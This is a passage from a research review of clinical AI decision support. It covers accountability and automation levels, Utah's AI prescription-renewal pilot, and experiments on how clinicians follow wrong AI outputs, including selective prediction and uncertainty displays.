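Two of these recommendations are surprising: when clinicians lack control, a hospital could move accountability away from them or take them out of the task altogether. Both come largely from theory, whereas the data scientists and clinicians agreed that control and responsibility should stay with clinicians at levels 2 and 3.

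### Moving accountability away from the clinician

The case for moving accountability from clinicians to developers rests partly on fairness and partly on incentives. Clinicians can't test a tool properly or limit its use to patients like those in the training data. Developers can, and they have a reason to if they must answer for the tool's mistakes. Grote and colleagues also mention another measure that clinicians can't take, "freezing" a model once it is accurate enough so that its behaviour stops changing.

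Clinicians rarely lose control completely. A nurse who cannot interpret a risk score can still see that the patient is confused and sweating. If accountability motivates people, as the theory holds, she has less reason to look at the patient once she is no longer accountable for acting on the score. Grote and colleagues partly recognise this, since they want organisations to prevent users from misusing any control they still have.

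Developers may also lack control. Grote and colleagues point out that even the people who build deep neural networks often cannot predict what the networks will do, and they propose that accountability should then pass to senior management. Senior managers understand the tool less than the developers do, but they can decide not to release it.

The flowchart's most doubtful recommendation is that a hospital may use a tool that is neither highly reliable nor interpretable if someone other than the physician is accountable. This may be fairer to the physician, but it does not help the patient she treats today. It may lead to better tools later if the developer responds to the incentive. It is also unclear whether courts would accept this transfer of accountability.

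### Taking the clinician out of the task

The argument for automating a reliable tool is stronger, because a human check can add mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose that a share *q* of a tool's outputs are wrong. A clinician reviews them all, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes a share *f* of the right ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, her review reduces the number of mistakes only when

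q × c > (1 − q) × f.

In a hypothetical case, a clinician reviewing an AI tool's outputs corrects half of the wrong ones and changes 2% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the review lowers the error rate to 6.8%. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, the same review raises the error rate to about 2.5%, and patients would be better off without the review.

The formula also shows why interpretation matters. If the clinician cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, *c* equals *f*, and her review helps only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. But she can also catch the tool's mistakes without interpreting it, by examining the patient and comparing the output with her own judgement.

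Bienefeld and colleagues define "near perfect" reliability as human level or above, which seems too low a standard. If a physician and a tool are each wrong 10% of the time when working alone, the tool has reached human level, but the review in the example still prevents almost a third of its mistakes. A hospital should automate the task when review no longer helps, which it can learn only by measuring *c* and *f* with its own staff. Some mistakes also matter far more than others. One data scientist defended automatic monitoring by saying that patients would not die if the system sometimes failed. That claim is hard to accept in intensive care if nurses have stopped watching.

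The US state of Utah began testing both ideas in January 2026, though outside hospitals. Under an agreement with the state, an AI system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug category. After that, the AI can process renewals on its own, and the company checks a random 10%. A malpractice insurance policy covers the AI itself. One of the data scientists in Zurich had predicted that AI would never prescribe without a human because it cannot take legal liability, and this arrangement avoids that obstacle.

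Accountability has only partly moved to Doctronic, however. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company while it keeps to its contract. Doctronic is therefore accountable to the state for the terms of the contract, but not for everything a doctor would be.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Even if the doctors agreed with the system in every other case, overall agreement would be about 94%, below the 99.2% Doctronic cited at launch. The doctors may have been wrong in some of the disagreements, but it would be difficult to call the system almost perfect on these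 figures.

A review of 250 renewals is also too small to detect rare mistakes. If the system makes one serious mistake per 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) that the first 250 will include none. The later 10% sample should eventually reveal such mistakes, but only after some patients have received the prescriptions. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* quotes the legal scholar Sara Gerke, who argues that clinicians need to stay involved because patients' health constantly changes.

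Utah has since given AI a larger task under closer oversight. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October the state approved another company's AI to write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review.

### How standardised work could reduce autonomy

The same Zurich team then studied how the chosen levels would affect people's jobs. In *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) used the observations from the six units and interviewed 12 head physicians and senior nurses. They assessed five features of the work, including autonomy, flexibility and opportunities to solve problems, and predicted how each would change.

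Staff in the units studied already had a lot of autonomy and solved problems where they arose. The units had many guidelines, but one head nurse did not find them restrictive because she could adapt her actions to each patient. She compared guidelines to crash barriers, which protect people but must not be too narrow.

Bienefeld and colleagues warn that AI could upset this balance if hospitals standardise work so that the software performs well. For example, a model might need a blood test every four hours and a nursing assessment in fixed categories. Clinicians could ignore its predictions, but a nurse would have to wake a patient for a test she would otherwise have postponed, and she would have nowhere to record an observation that does not fit the categories. She would have less freedom even though no recommendation is binding. This loss would not appear in override logs, because she has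 nothing to override, or in a survey limited to the tool's advice.

The predicted effects differ for physicians and nurses. Physicians would probably keep their autonomy in diagnosis and prescribing, where AI would only assist them, but could lose some in data analysis, where the software would lead. Nurses currently depend on physicians for many decisions. The head of nurse education described nurses who can see that a patient needs a drug but have to wait for a physician. She wished they could check with an AI and then act.

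Nurses would gain autonomy from an AI tool only if the hospital and regulators also changed nurses' training, roles and legal responsibilities. Without those changes, nurses would have a better analysis of the patient's data but would still have to wait for a signature. Physicians, however, could lose autonomy as soon as the hospital introduces the tool.

Automatic monitoring could let nurses leave the bedside without missing an emergency, but they also do much of their problem-solving while monitoring patients. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that experienced nurses could use AI to test their hunches about a patient before raising them with a physician.

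All of these effects are predictions, since the researchers observed the units without the AI they were assessing. They observed only morning shifts, not nights, when fewer senior colleagues may be around to ask. The study's figure of about 559 observed nurses and physicians appears to add up the staff on all 30 shifts, so it probably counts some people more than once.

### An antibiotic tool that physicians knew to be unreliable

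The KINBIOTICS project is an example of level 2 prescribing with a working prototype. For *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 intensive care physicians at three German hospitals in October and November 2023, then held a focus group at each hospital.

Every physician saw the same five sepsis cases. For each one, the tool recommended an antibiotic on admission and again when the laboratory results arrived, usually two to three days later. The interviewers warned them that the recommendations were probably not yet reliable. The table shows how many physicians agreed with the recommendations (not everyone gave an answer each time).

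| Case | Agreed with the first recommendation | Agreed with the later recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| 2 | 11 of 18 | 1 of 19 |
| 3 | 3 of 19 | 2 of 18 |
| 4 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| 5 | 13 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

The paper reports that most respondents agreed with the tool in each case, but its figures contradict this for case 3 and for the later recommendation in case 2. Across all five cases, physicians agreed with 62% of the first recommendations and 46% of the later ones.

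The tool often recommended piperacillin/tazobactam, an antibiotic combination that acts against a wide range of bacteria, because it was by far the most common treatment in the training data. But one of the project's goals was to reduce reliance on such drugs. One physician called the combination "an absolute no-go" for one of the infections. Younger physicians tended to agree with the tool, while more experienced ones were more confident in accepting or rejecting its advice.

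The Zurich flowchart covers whether clinicians can interpret a tool, but it does not account for differences between them. A senior physician who recognises a poor recommendation has enough control to be accountable for the prescription, while a junior colleague looking at the same screen may not. Physicians of all levels had less control when the fields for important test results were empty, because this made recommendations hard to judge.

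The physicians all understood that the tool would support them rather than replace them, and they did not object to that. But they also expected to have to document and justify any departure from its advice. If only disagreement requires an explanation, following a bad recommendation is less work than rejecting it. A hospital that wanted to avoid this bias could require the same short explanation for both, or for neither.

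The prototype had standardised care around what physicians had prescribed most often in the past. Many of the physicians wanted the developers to build treatment guidelines into the model, which would standardise care further, but in a way they already accepted and could check.

These findings do not measure overreliance, because the paper does not give a correct answer for each case. The interviewees were also volunteers, and nobody used the tool to treat a real patient.

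### What newer studies have found

All three studies predate current AI models. The 2024 Zurich paper was submitted in June 2023, a preprint of the 2025 analysis appeared in July 2023, and the KINBIOTICS prototype used random forests, a much older method that combines many decision trees. The judgements about what AI can do are the most out of date. One data scientist thought AI was "far too narrow" for diagnosis, which no longer describes general-purpose models. The data scientists placed conversation with patients at level 1 partly because they thought AI could not imitate human social skills, but the published paper cites a study in which experts rated ChatGPT's written answers to patients as more empathetic than physicians'.

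All the data scientists opposed AI talking to patients, even if the technology could do it, so this objection may well persist as models improve. The argument about control and accountability also does not depend on a particular generation of models. It could become more pressing if more capable models are harder to predict.

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. They asked about agentic AI, a newer kind of system that can plan and carry out a series of steps by itself, such as arranging a discharge and the follow-up appointments. Like the participants in Zurich, the interviewees were more willing to hand over administrative work than clinical judgement.

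The interviewees expected to remain accountable for work that AI took over. "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible," one physician said. The same physician feared slowly losing control over the work as the system decided more. Keeping responsibility while losing control is the mismatch that the Zurich team warned about. Other interviewees expected their role to change towards supervision but did not see this as a loss.

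Several interviewees also doubted that automation would save much effort, because they would have to check what the system had done. One nurse worried about never being "fully 'done'" while it kept running in the background. The system would restrict her by requiring her continued attention, whereas a blocked order restricts what a clinician can do. The interviewees had volunteered for the study and were mostly describing what they expected to happen.

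In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, another 2026 interview study, critical care nurses were open to working alongside AI and robots if people could decide when to use, delay or stop them. One nurse wanted a robot to ask first, so that she could decide whether it should go ahead. Most of the clinicians interviewed at Emory similarly chose the opt-in alert.

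*Flight rules for clinical AI*, also from 2026, differs from the Zurich team on accountability. It argues that very few medical algorithms really work independently and that clinicians should remain accountable as the "pilot-in-command", with AI as a copilot. The aviation comparison can also support the Zurich argument. Grote and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the pilots were in command but could not override flawed software.

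Dividing the work well also doesn't guarantee better results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the team beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This is some evidence against having the software finish its analysis before the clinician starts theirs, which is one way a hospital might implement level 3.

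## Experiments on whether clinicians follow wrong outputs

Experiments with known right answers can show how often clinicians catch an AI tool's mistakes. Wrong outputs have misled many clinicians in these experiments, including specialists and physicians with training in AI, but estimates of the problem's size depend heavily on how researchers count it.

### What agreement with a tool hides

Two rates describe how well a clinician uses a tool:

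overreliance = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs.

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, in 100 cases and is right in 80. Clinician A follows 72 of the 80 right outputs and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, while clinician B follows 64 and 4. Because there are only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects a wrong output always gives the right answer. A rejects 8 wrong outputs and B rejects 16, so both make 80 correct decisions (72 + 8 and 64 + 16).

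| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 84 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Overreliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Underreliance | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

A's higher agreement rate does not show that A used the tool better than B. A clinician who agrees 84 times could make as few as 64 correct decisions, if she follows all 20 wrong outputs, or as many as 96, if she follows only four of them. Accuracy is not enough either, because A and B make different mistakes. If following a wrong output means giving a dangerous drug and rejecting a right one means a short delay, B is safer. Neither is more accurate than the tool alone, which would have been right 80 times.

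The overreliance rate can overstate a tool's influence, because a clinician who agrees with a wrong output may have made the same mistake without it. Suppose physicians follow a wrong suggestion in 60 of 100 consultations, but would have made the same mistake in 40 of those 60 without seeing it. The suggestion then accounts for only 20 of the 60 errors. To measure how much overreliance a tool causes, researchers need to know what the physicians would have decided without it.

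Both rates also require a known right answer and a clear choice between following and rejecting, and many treatment decisions meet neither condition. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians using a tool that recommended fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Some ignored it and others relied on it, but many "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. Counting their responses as either followed or rejected would misdescribe them, and nobody could say for certain which treatment was best.

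### Flawed advice from image readers and language models

Experiments with imaging tools found that wrong outputs had large effects on clinicians even before language models became common. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

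More recent trials have tested advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

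Physicians offered flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free advice in all six. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases with flawed advice, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

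The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It does show that the course did not fully protect them from being misled by that advice. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received the flawed advice, and the group that also saw cues about its likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher.

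Neither result shows how often physicians gave up a right answer. To measure that, researchers need to record each physician's own answer first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their 46 participants came from 21 countries and all worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model tool, along with the passages it cited, and could change their own answer.

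Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the advice could change the result:

- **The physician was wrong and CORA was right.** Physicians adopted the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%).
- **The physician was right and CORA was wrong.** Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

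These physicians gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted, so they were not simply deferring to it. Accuracy still rose because there were many more cases in which CORA could help than cases in which it could harm. With a less accurate tool, the same habits could have lowered accuracy. Physicians resisted a wrong answer much less often when they thought a cited passage supported it (8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 otherwise).

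Every physician in the study answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. The study was not a randomised trial, and its estimate for wrong advice is based on just 48 decisions.

A very accurate tool can do little harm overall even if its users are not especially good at catching its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which the same pathologists worked with and without AI. The tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings and harmfully misled the pathologist in 12 of those 120, which is 10% of the readings where it was wrong but only 0.2% of all assisted readings. The 0.2% matters more to patients if a hospital uses this tool on similar slides, while the 10% is a better guide to how the pathologists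 would cope with a less accurate tool.

### Whether clinicians learn that a tool is wrong

Hospital clinicians sometimes learn later that an output was wrong, which could make them more careful. Two recent experiments gave participants such feedback after every case, but it helped less than one might hope.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 invented patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, an underreliance rate of 16%. Choudhury and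 colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true overreliance rate may be slightly higher.

Trust fell by 0.027 points per case on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the session, even though the tool was wrong more often than right. The decline appeared in one of the two sets of cases. Participants may have had no good way to use the feedback, because they could not tell from one wrong recommendation whether the next would be wrong. Most were nurses judging diagnoses, and the study was not designed to test their diagnostic skill. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences.

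In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made the evidence easier to use by having the tool repeat the same mistake. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give 60 fictitious patients a drug for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was false, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

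The physicians saw the result for each patient immediately, but they still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Many patients went without a drug that would have worked equally well for them. When the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 50 was correct, their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

The second rating is almost exactly right, though Vinas and colleagues do not emphasize this. Physicians treated nearly all the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw only about three who went untreated, too few to judge how many would have recovered without treatment. In the other group they saw about 13 untreated patients. Following the label may partly explain the physicians' failure to learn, because it removed the comparison that would have shown the label was wrong.

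This cannot explain the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians treated 37% of the "less sensitive" patients, which left about 19 untreated patients for comparison. They still rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at 47, when the right answer was 0.

Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels from a human source, so the results do not show that physicians defer to AI in particular. The disease was also deliberately unfamiliar. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who knows nothing about a disease has some reason to believe a classification that she assumes somebody has tested. Physicians would probably be harder to mislead about a disease they know well, such as pneumonia.

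### A tool that withholds its wrong predictions

If clinicians follow wrong outputs, one remedy is selective prediction, in which software withholds an output that might do harm, typically because it is uncertain, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers have mostly evaluated this with simulations, which assume that a clinician who sees no prediction decides exactly as she would without the tool.

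In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is often caused by heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or together. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so every case required three separate decisions.

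Each clinician judged nine cases, the first three without AI. The team then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the tool's predictions for the remaining six cases, as scores from 0 to 100 for each cause. Three of these six cases included at least one wrong prediction. The other 134 clinicians saw the same scores, except that the software withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Before they could continue, they had to confirm that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

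The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions hurt the clinicians' decisions. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when they were shown, about 11 percentage points above the level without AI. A hospital that already has the tool would therefore see withholding its doubtful outputs as an improvement. A hospital without one might be more concerned about the missed cases, since untreated respiratory failure may be more dangerous than an unnecessary drug.

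Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed cases. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that they understood the message. Or they may have focused on the predictions that remained on the screen. For example, a physician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may think less about pneumonia.

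The results only partly fit the first explanation. If clinicians had read a missing prediction as "no", they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but the rates were almost identical (41% and 40%). The second explanation has a similar problem. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the software withheld predictions, so uncertainty may have made some of them hesitate to treat. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

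The study also tested an unusually accurate version of selective prediction. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so the software could withhold every wrong prediction. It also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of all those withheld, to make the test more realistic. A tool in a hospital has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. It would withhold more correct ones and still display high-confidence errors, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

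The comparison with no AI also has a weakness. Everyone judged the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected their later judgements. Randomisation protects the comparison between the two AI groups, but the main significance tests compare each group with no AI. The advantage of 55% over 50% is therefore less certain than the harm from wrong predictions.

### When the pair beats both the clinician and the tool

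*Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 52 studies, found that a clinician and a tool together outperformed either alone less often than expected. Hospitals often assume that the combination will do better. The summary of the meta-analysis in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* doesn't give a percentage for how often teams succeeded.

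The condition under which a human check reduces mistakes also explains why this is difficult. If a tool is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and the clinician's overreliance is *o* and her underreliance *u*, she improves on the tool only when

(1 − a)(1 − o) > a × u.

A clinician who follows half of a tool's wrong outputs is more accurate than the tool only if she rejects few of its correct ones. She must reject fewer than 12.5% of them if the tool is right 80% of the time, and fewer than 2.6% if it is right 95% of the time. The participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study rejected 16% of correct outputs, which would be too many in either case.

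The better a tool is, the harder it is for a clinician to add anything to its output, and trials of language models have found roughly this. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, the median diagnostic score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a tool that outperformed them, which looks more like underreliance than overreliance.

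Later trials were more favourable to clinicians using AI, but only in comparison with clinicians working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians using AI diagnosed better than those using conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI. Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists did not exceed CORA's own accuracy either. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that they did not always beat the model alone. Newer models have since overtaken most of those used in these studies, so outperforming the AI has probably become harder.

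Clinicians are still needed because the written cases already contain the relevant findings, whereas on a ward somebody has to notice them. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for teams, but they usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

When clinicians see the AI's output also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues found that working side by side beats handing over the case, but this does not show whether clinicians should form an opinion before seeing the output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, especially if it came with an explanation.

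More deference to the AI is harmful when its suggestion is wrong and useful when it is right, so this result does not show that clinicians should always answer before seeing the suggestion. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and clinicians did better with either than with conventional resources. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first probably makes most sense for tools that are wrong fairly often. With a very accurate tool, committing first might mainly give them a reason to defend their own mistakes.

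### Experience, profession and specialty

Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong outputs. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. All three groups rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, so the experienced radiologists were not simply ignoring the tool. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

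Rejecting more wrong advice is not always a sign of better judgement. Sivaraman and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, experienced clinicians often dismissed recommendations whatever their quality, while novices relied too much on wrong ones. Such an experienced physician would resemble clinician B, with less overreliance than A but more underreliance. A study has to report rates of both overreliance and underreliance to show whether experience improves the use of a tool or only reduces it.

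Jabbour and colleagues compared 191 physicians with 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. Wrong AI predictions reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points for physicians and 18 for the other group. Withholding those predictions restored only 2 of the 10 points for physicians, but 13 of the 18 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before seemed to cope better with missing predictions. Their rate of missed treatment was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians who had not used one. Experience with such tools might teach people how to interpret a missing prediction. However, the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to formally test differences between subgroups.

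These experiments do not allow a fair comparison between specialties. The lung pathologists were harmfully misled in 10% of readings with a wrong prediction, while the dermatologists gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted. This difference does not show that pathologists are more careful, because the first figure counts all readings with a wrong prediction, including any that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, and the second counts only cases in which the dermatologist had been right. The tools and the difficulty of the cases also differed.

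### Whether clinicians who report low trust rely less

The experiments give only weak support to the assumption, often made in surveys, that low trust is a sign that clinicians will not use a tool or that it protects against overreliance. Across the studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, participants with negative attitudes towards AI agreed with its recommendations less often, but none of the studies tested whether these attitudes affected their performance. Agreeing less often reduces overreliance only if some of the rejected outputs are wrong, and it may also increase underreliance.

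Vinas and colleagues expected physicians with a more positive attitude to AI, or more faith in this system, to be more influenced by its false labels. They found no significant relationship between either measure and how often physicians gave the drug. The result for attitude was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.073), so a modest relationship may exist. The physicians also answered the questions about attitude and faith after the task, which could have changed their answers. Still, the questionnaire would have been little help in identifying the physicians least likely to be misled.

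Choudhury and colleagues measured trust in each recommendation separately. Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, which suggests that they noticed a problem, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. This is especially striking because one of the three items in the trust score was how likely they were to act on the recommendation.

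A person might follow advice she does not much trust for several reasons. She may have no better answer. As Choudhury and colleagues point out, she may also report low trust because she doubts her own ability to use the tool safely, and that kind of distrust would do little to help her overrule it. The resident on night duty orders antibiotics because she would have to justify dismissing the advice. Experiments with invented patients are unlikely to reproduce that pressure.

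Jabbour, Choudhury and Vinas did not ask participants in their experiments whether they felt restricted. A physician who resents a tool might reject its outputs regardless of their quality, as reactance theory predicts. This would make her less vulnerable to its mistakes but also less able to benefit from it. Researchers could test this by asking participants about restriction before the first case and comparing their answers with how often they follow correct and wrong outputs.

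## Whether explanations, uncertainty displays and training produce critical understanding

If clinicians often follow wrong outputs, one remedy is to help them understand the tools better. Developers can explain each output or show how uncertain it is, and hospitals can train staff. These measures produce critical understanding only if they make clinicians better at judging which outputs to follow. Many studies have instead measured whether clinicians liked an explanation or felt more confident, which is easier to measure.

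### What a clinician might need to know

A clinician might need to know how a model works, how well it performs on patients like hers, why it gave a particular output, or what to do next. Knowing one does not imply knowing the others. For example, a physician could understand how random forests work without knowing whether the training data included pregnant women.

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts what developers should tell clinicians about AI decision-support tools. Clinicians particularly wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data, so they wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. The paper cites INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk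 of breast cancer returning after curative treatment. When people used it to guide the choice of first treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations. They might have avoided this mistake if they had known which patients the tool was for, but knowing the algorithm would not have helped.

Developers usually summarise performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The clinicians found the AUC hard to act on. One AI expert said doctors know that a higher AUC is better and that 0.5 is no better than chance, but suspected that most of them think the figure applies equally to every patient.

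A clinician can't tell from the AUC alone how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition. Suppose a tool flags 80% of patients who have a condition and 10% of those who don't. If 10% of the patients on a ward have the condition, 47% of those flagged have it, but if 1% of the patients have it, the share falls to about 7%. The AUC could be the same on both wards, but a physician should respond to the flag quite differently.

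In November 2026 some of the same researchers published a second analysis of the interviews, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). It reports that clinicians cared more about how to interpret an output and act on it than about the model's inner workings, while AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance measures. The researchers also question an assumption behind their first analysis, that clinicians hesitate to use AI because they lack information. Some clinicians found the existing information too technical, while others wanted more of it.

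The two groups probably differ less than the second analysis suggests. In the first analysis, both groups wanted clinicians to know about the training data, and some AI experts complained that developers put a high AUC ahead of clinical usefulness. The interviews were about information and were not designed to explore other things that might affect how clinicians use a tool. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight had already used some form of AI.

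Some clinicians learned about a tool by experimenting with it. One said they would enter an age of 70 for an 80-year-old who seemed unusually vigorous, to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This could be a reasonable correction if age is the model's only indication of fitness. But if the model also uses walking ability, for example, it already accounts for some of the patient's fitness, and entering a false age counts that part twice. Clinicians need to know the model's inputs to avoid this error.

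AI experts suggested preventing misuse by having the software reject patients outside the tool's scope. Clinicians were divided, and some thought judging the scope was their job. Automatic rejection would protect clinicians who don't know a tool's limits, but those who do may feel restricted.

### Uncertainty bands that planners misread

Software can also show users how uncertain a prediction is. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 hospital staff in Augsburg, Germany. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who write the nurses' schedules, and four were registered nurses, who have to follow them.

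The team had built a prototype that forecasts how much care a ward's patients will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be absent unexpectedly, for example through illness. It marks days when the planned shifts look overstaffed or understaffed. Each forecast appears as a line, and in two of the three versions a lighter band around it shows the 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value 95% of the time. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the test questions, so the bands do not show the model's actual uncertainty.

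The width of the band shows the uncertainty. Suppose Monday's forecast is five nurses, with a band from three to seven, and Tuesday's is eight, with a band from seven to nine. Tuesday's band reaches higher, but Monday's forecast is more uncertain because its band is twice as wide.

Every participant used all three versions. One had no band, and another had the band and a button that opened a short explanation of how to read it. The third also let participants compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The researchers varied the order of the first two versions but always showed the third one last. The table gives average F1 scores for naming the right days, where 1 is perfect. The score falls when a participant names wrong days or misses right ones.

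| Question | No band | Band | Band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

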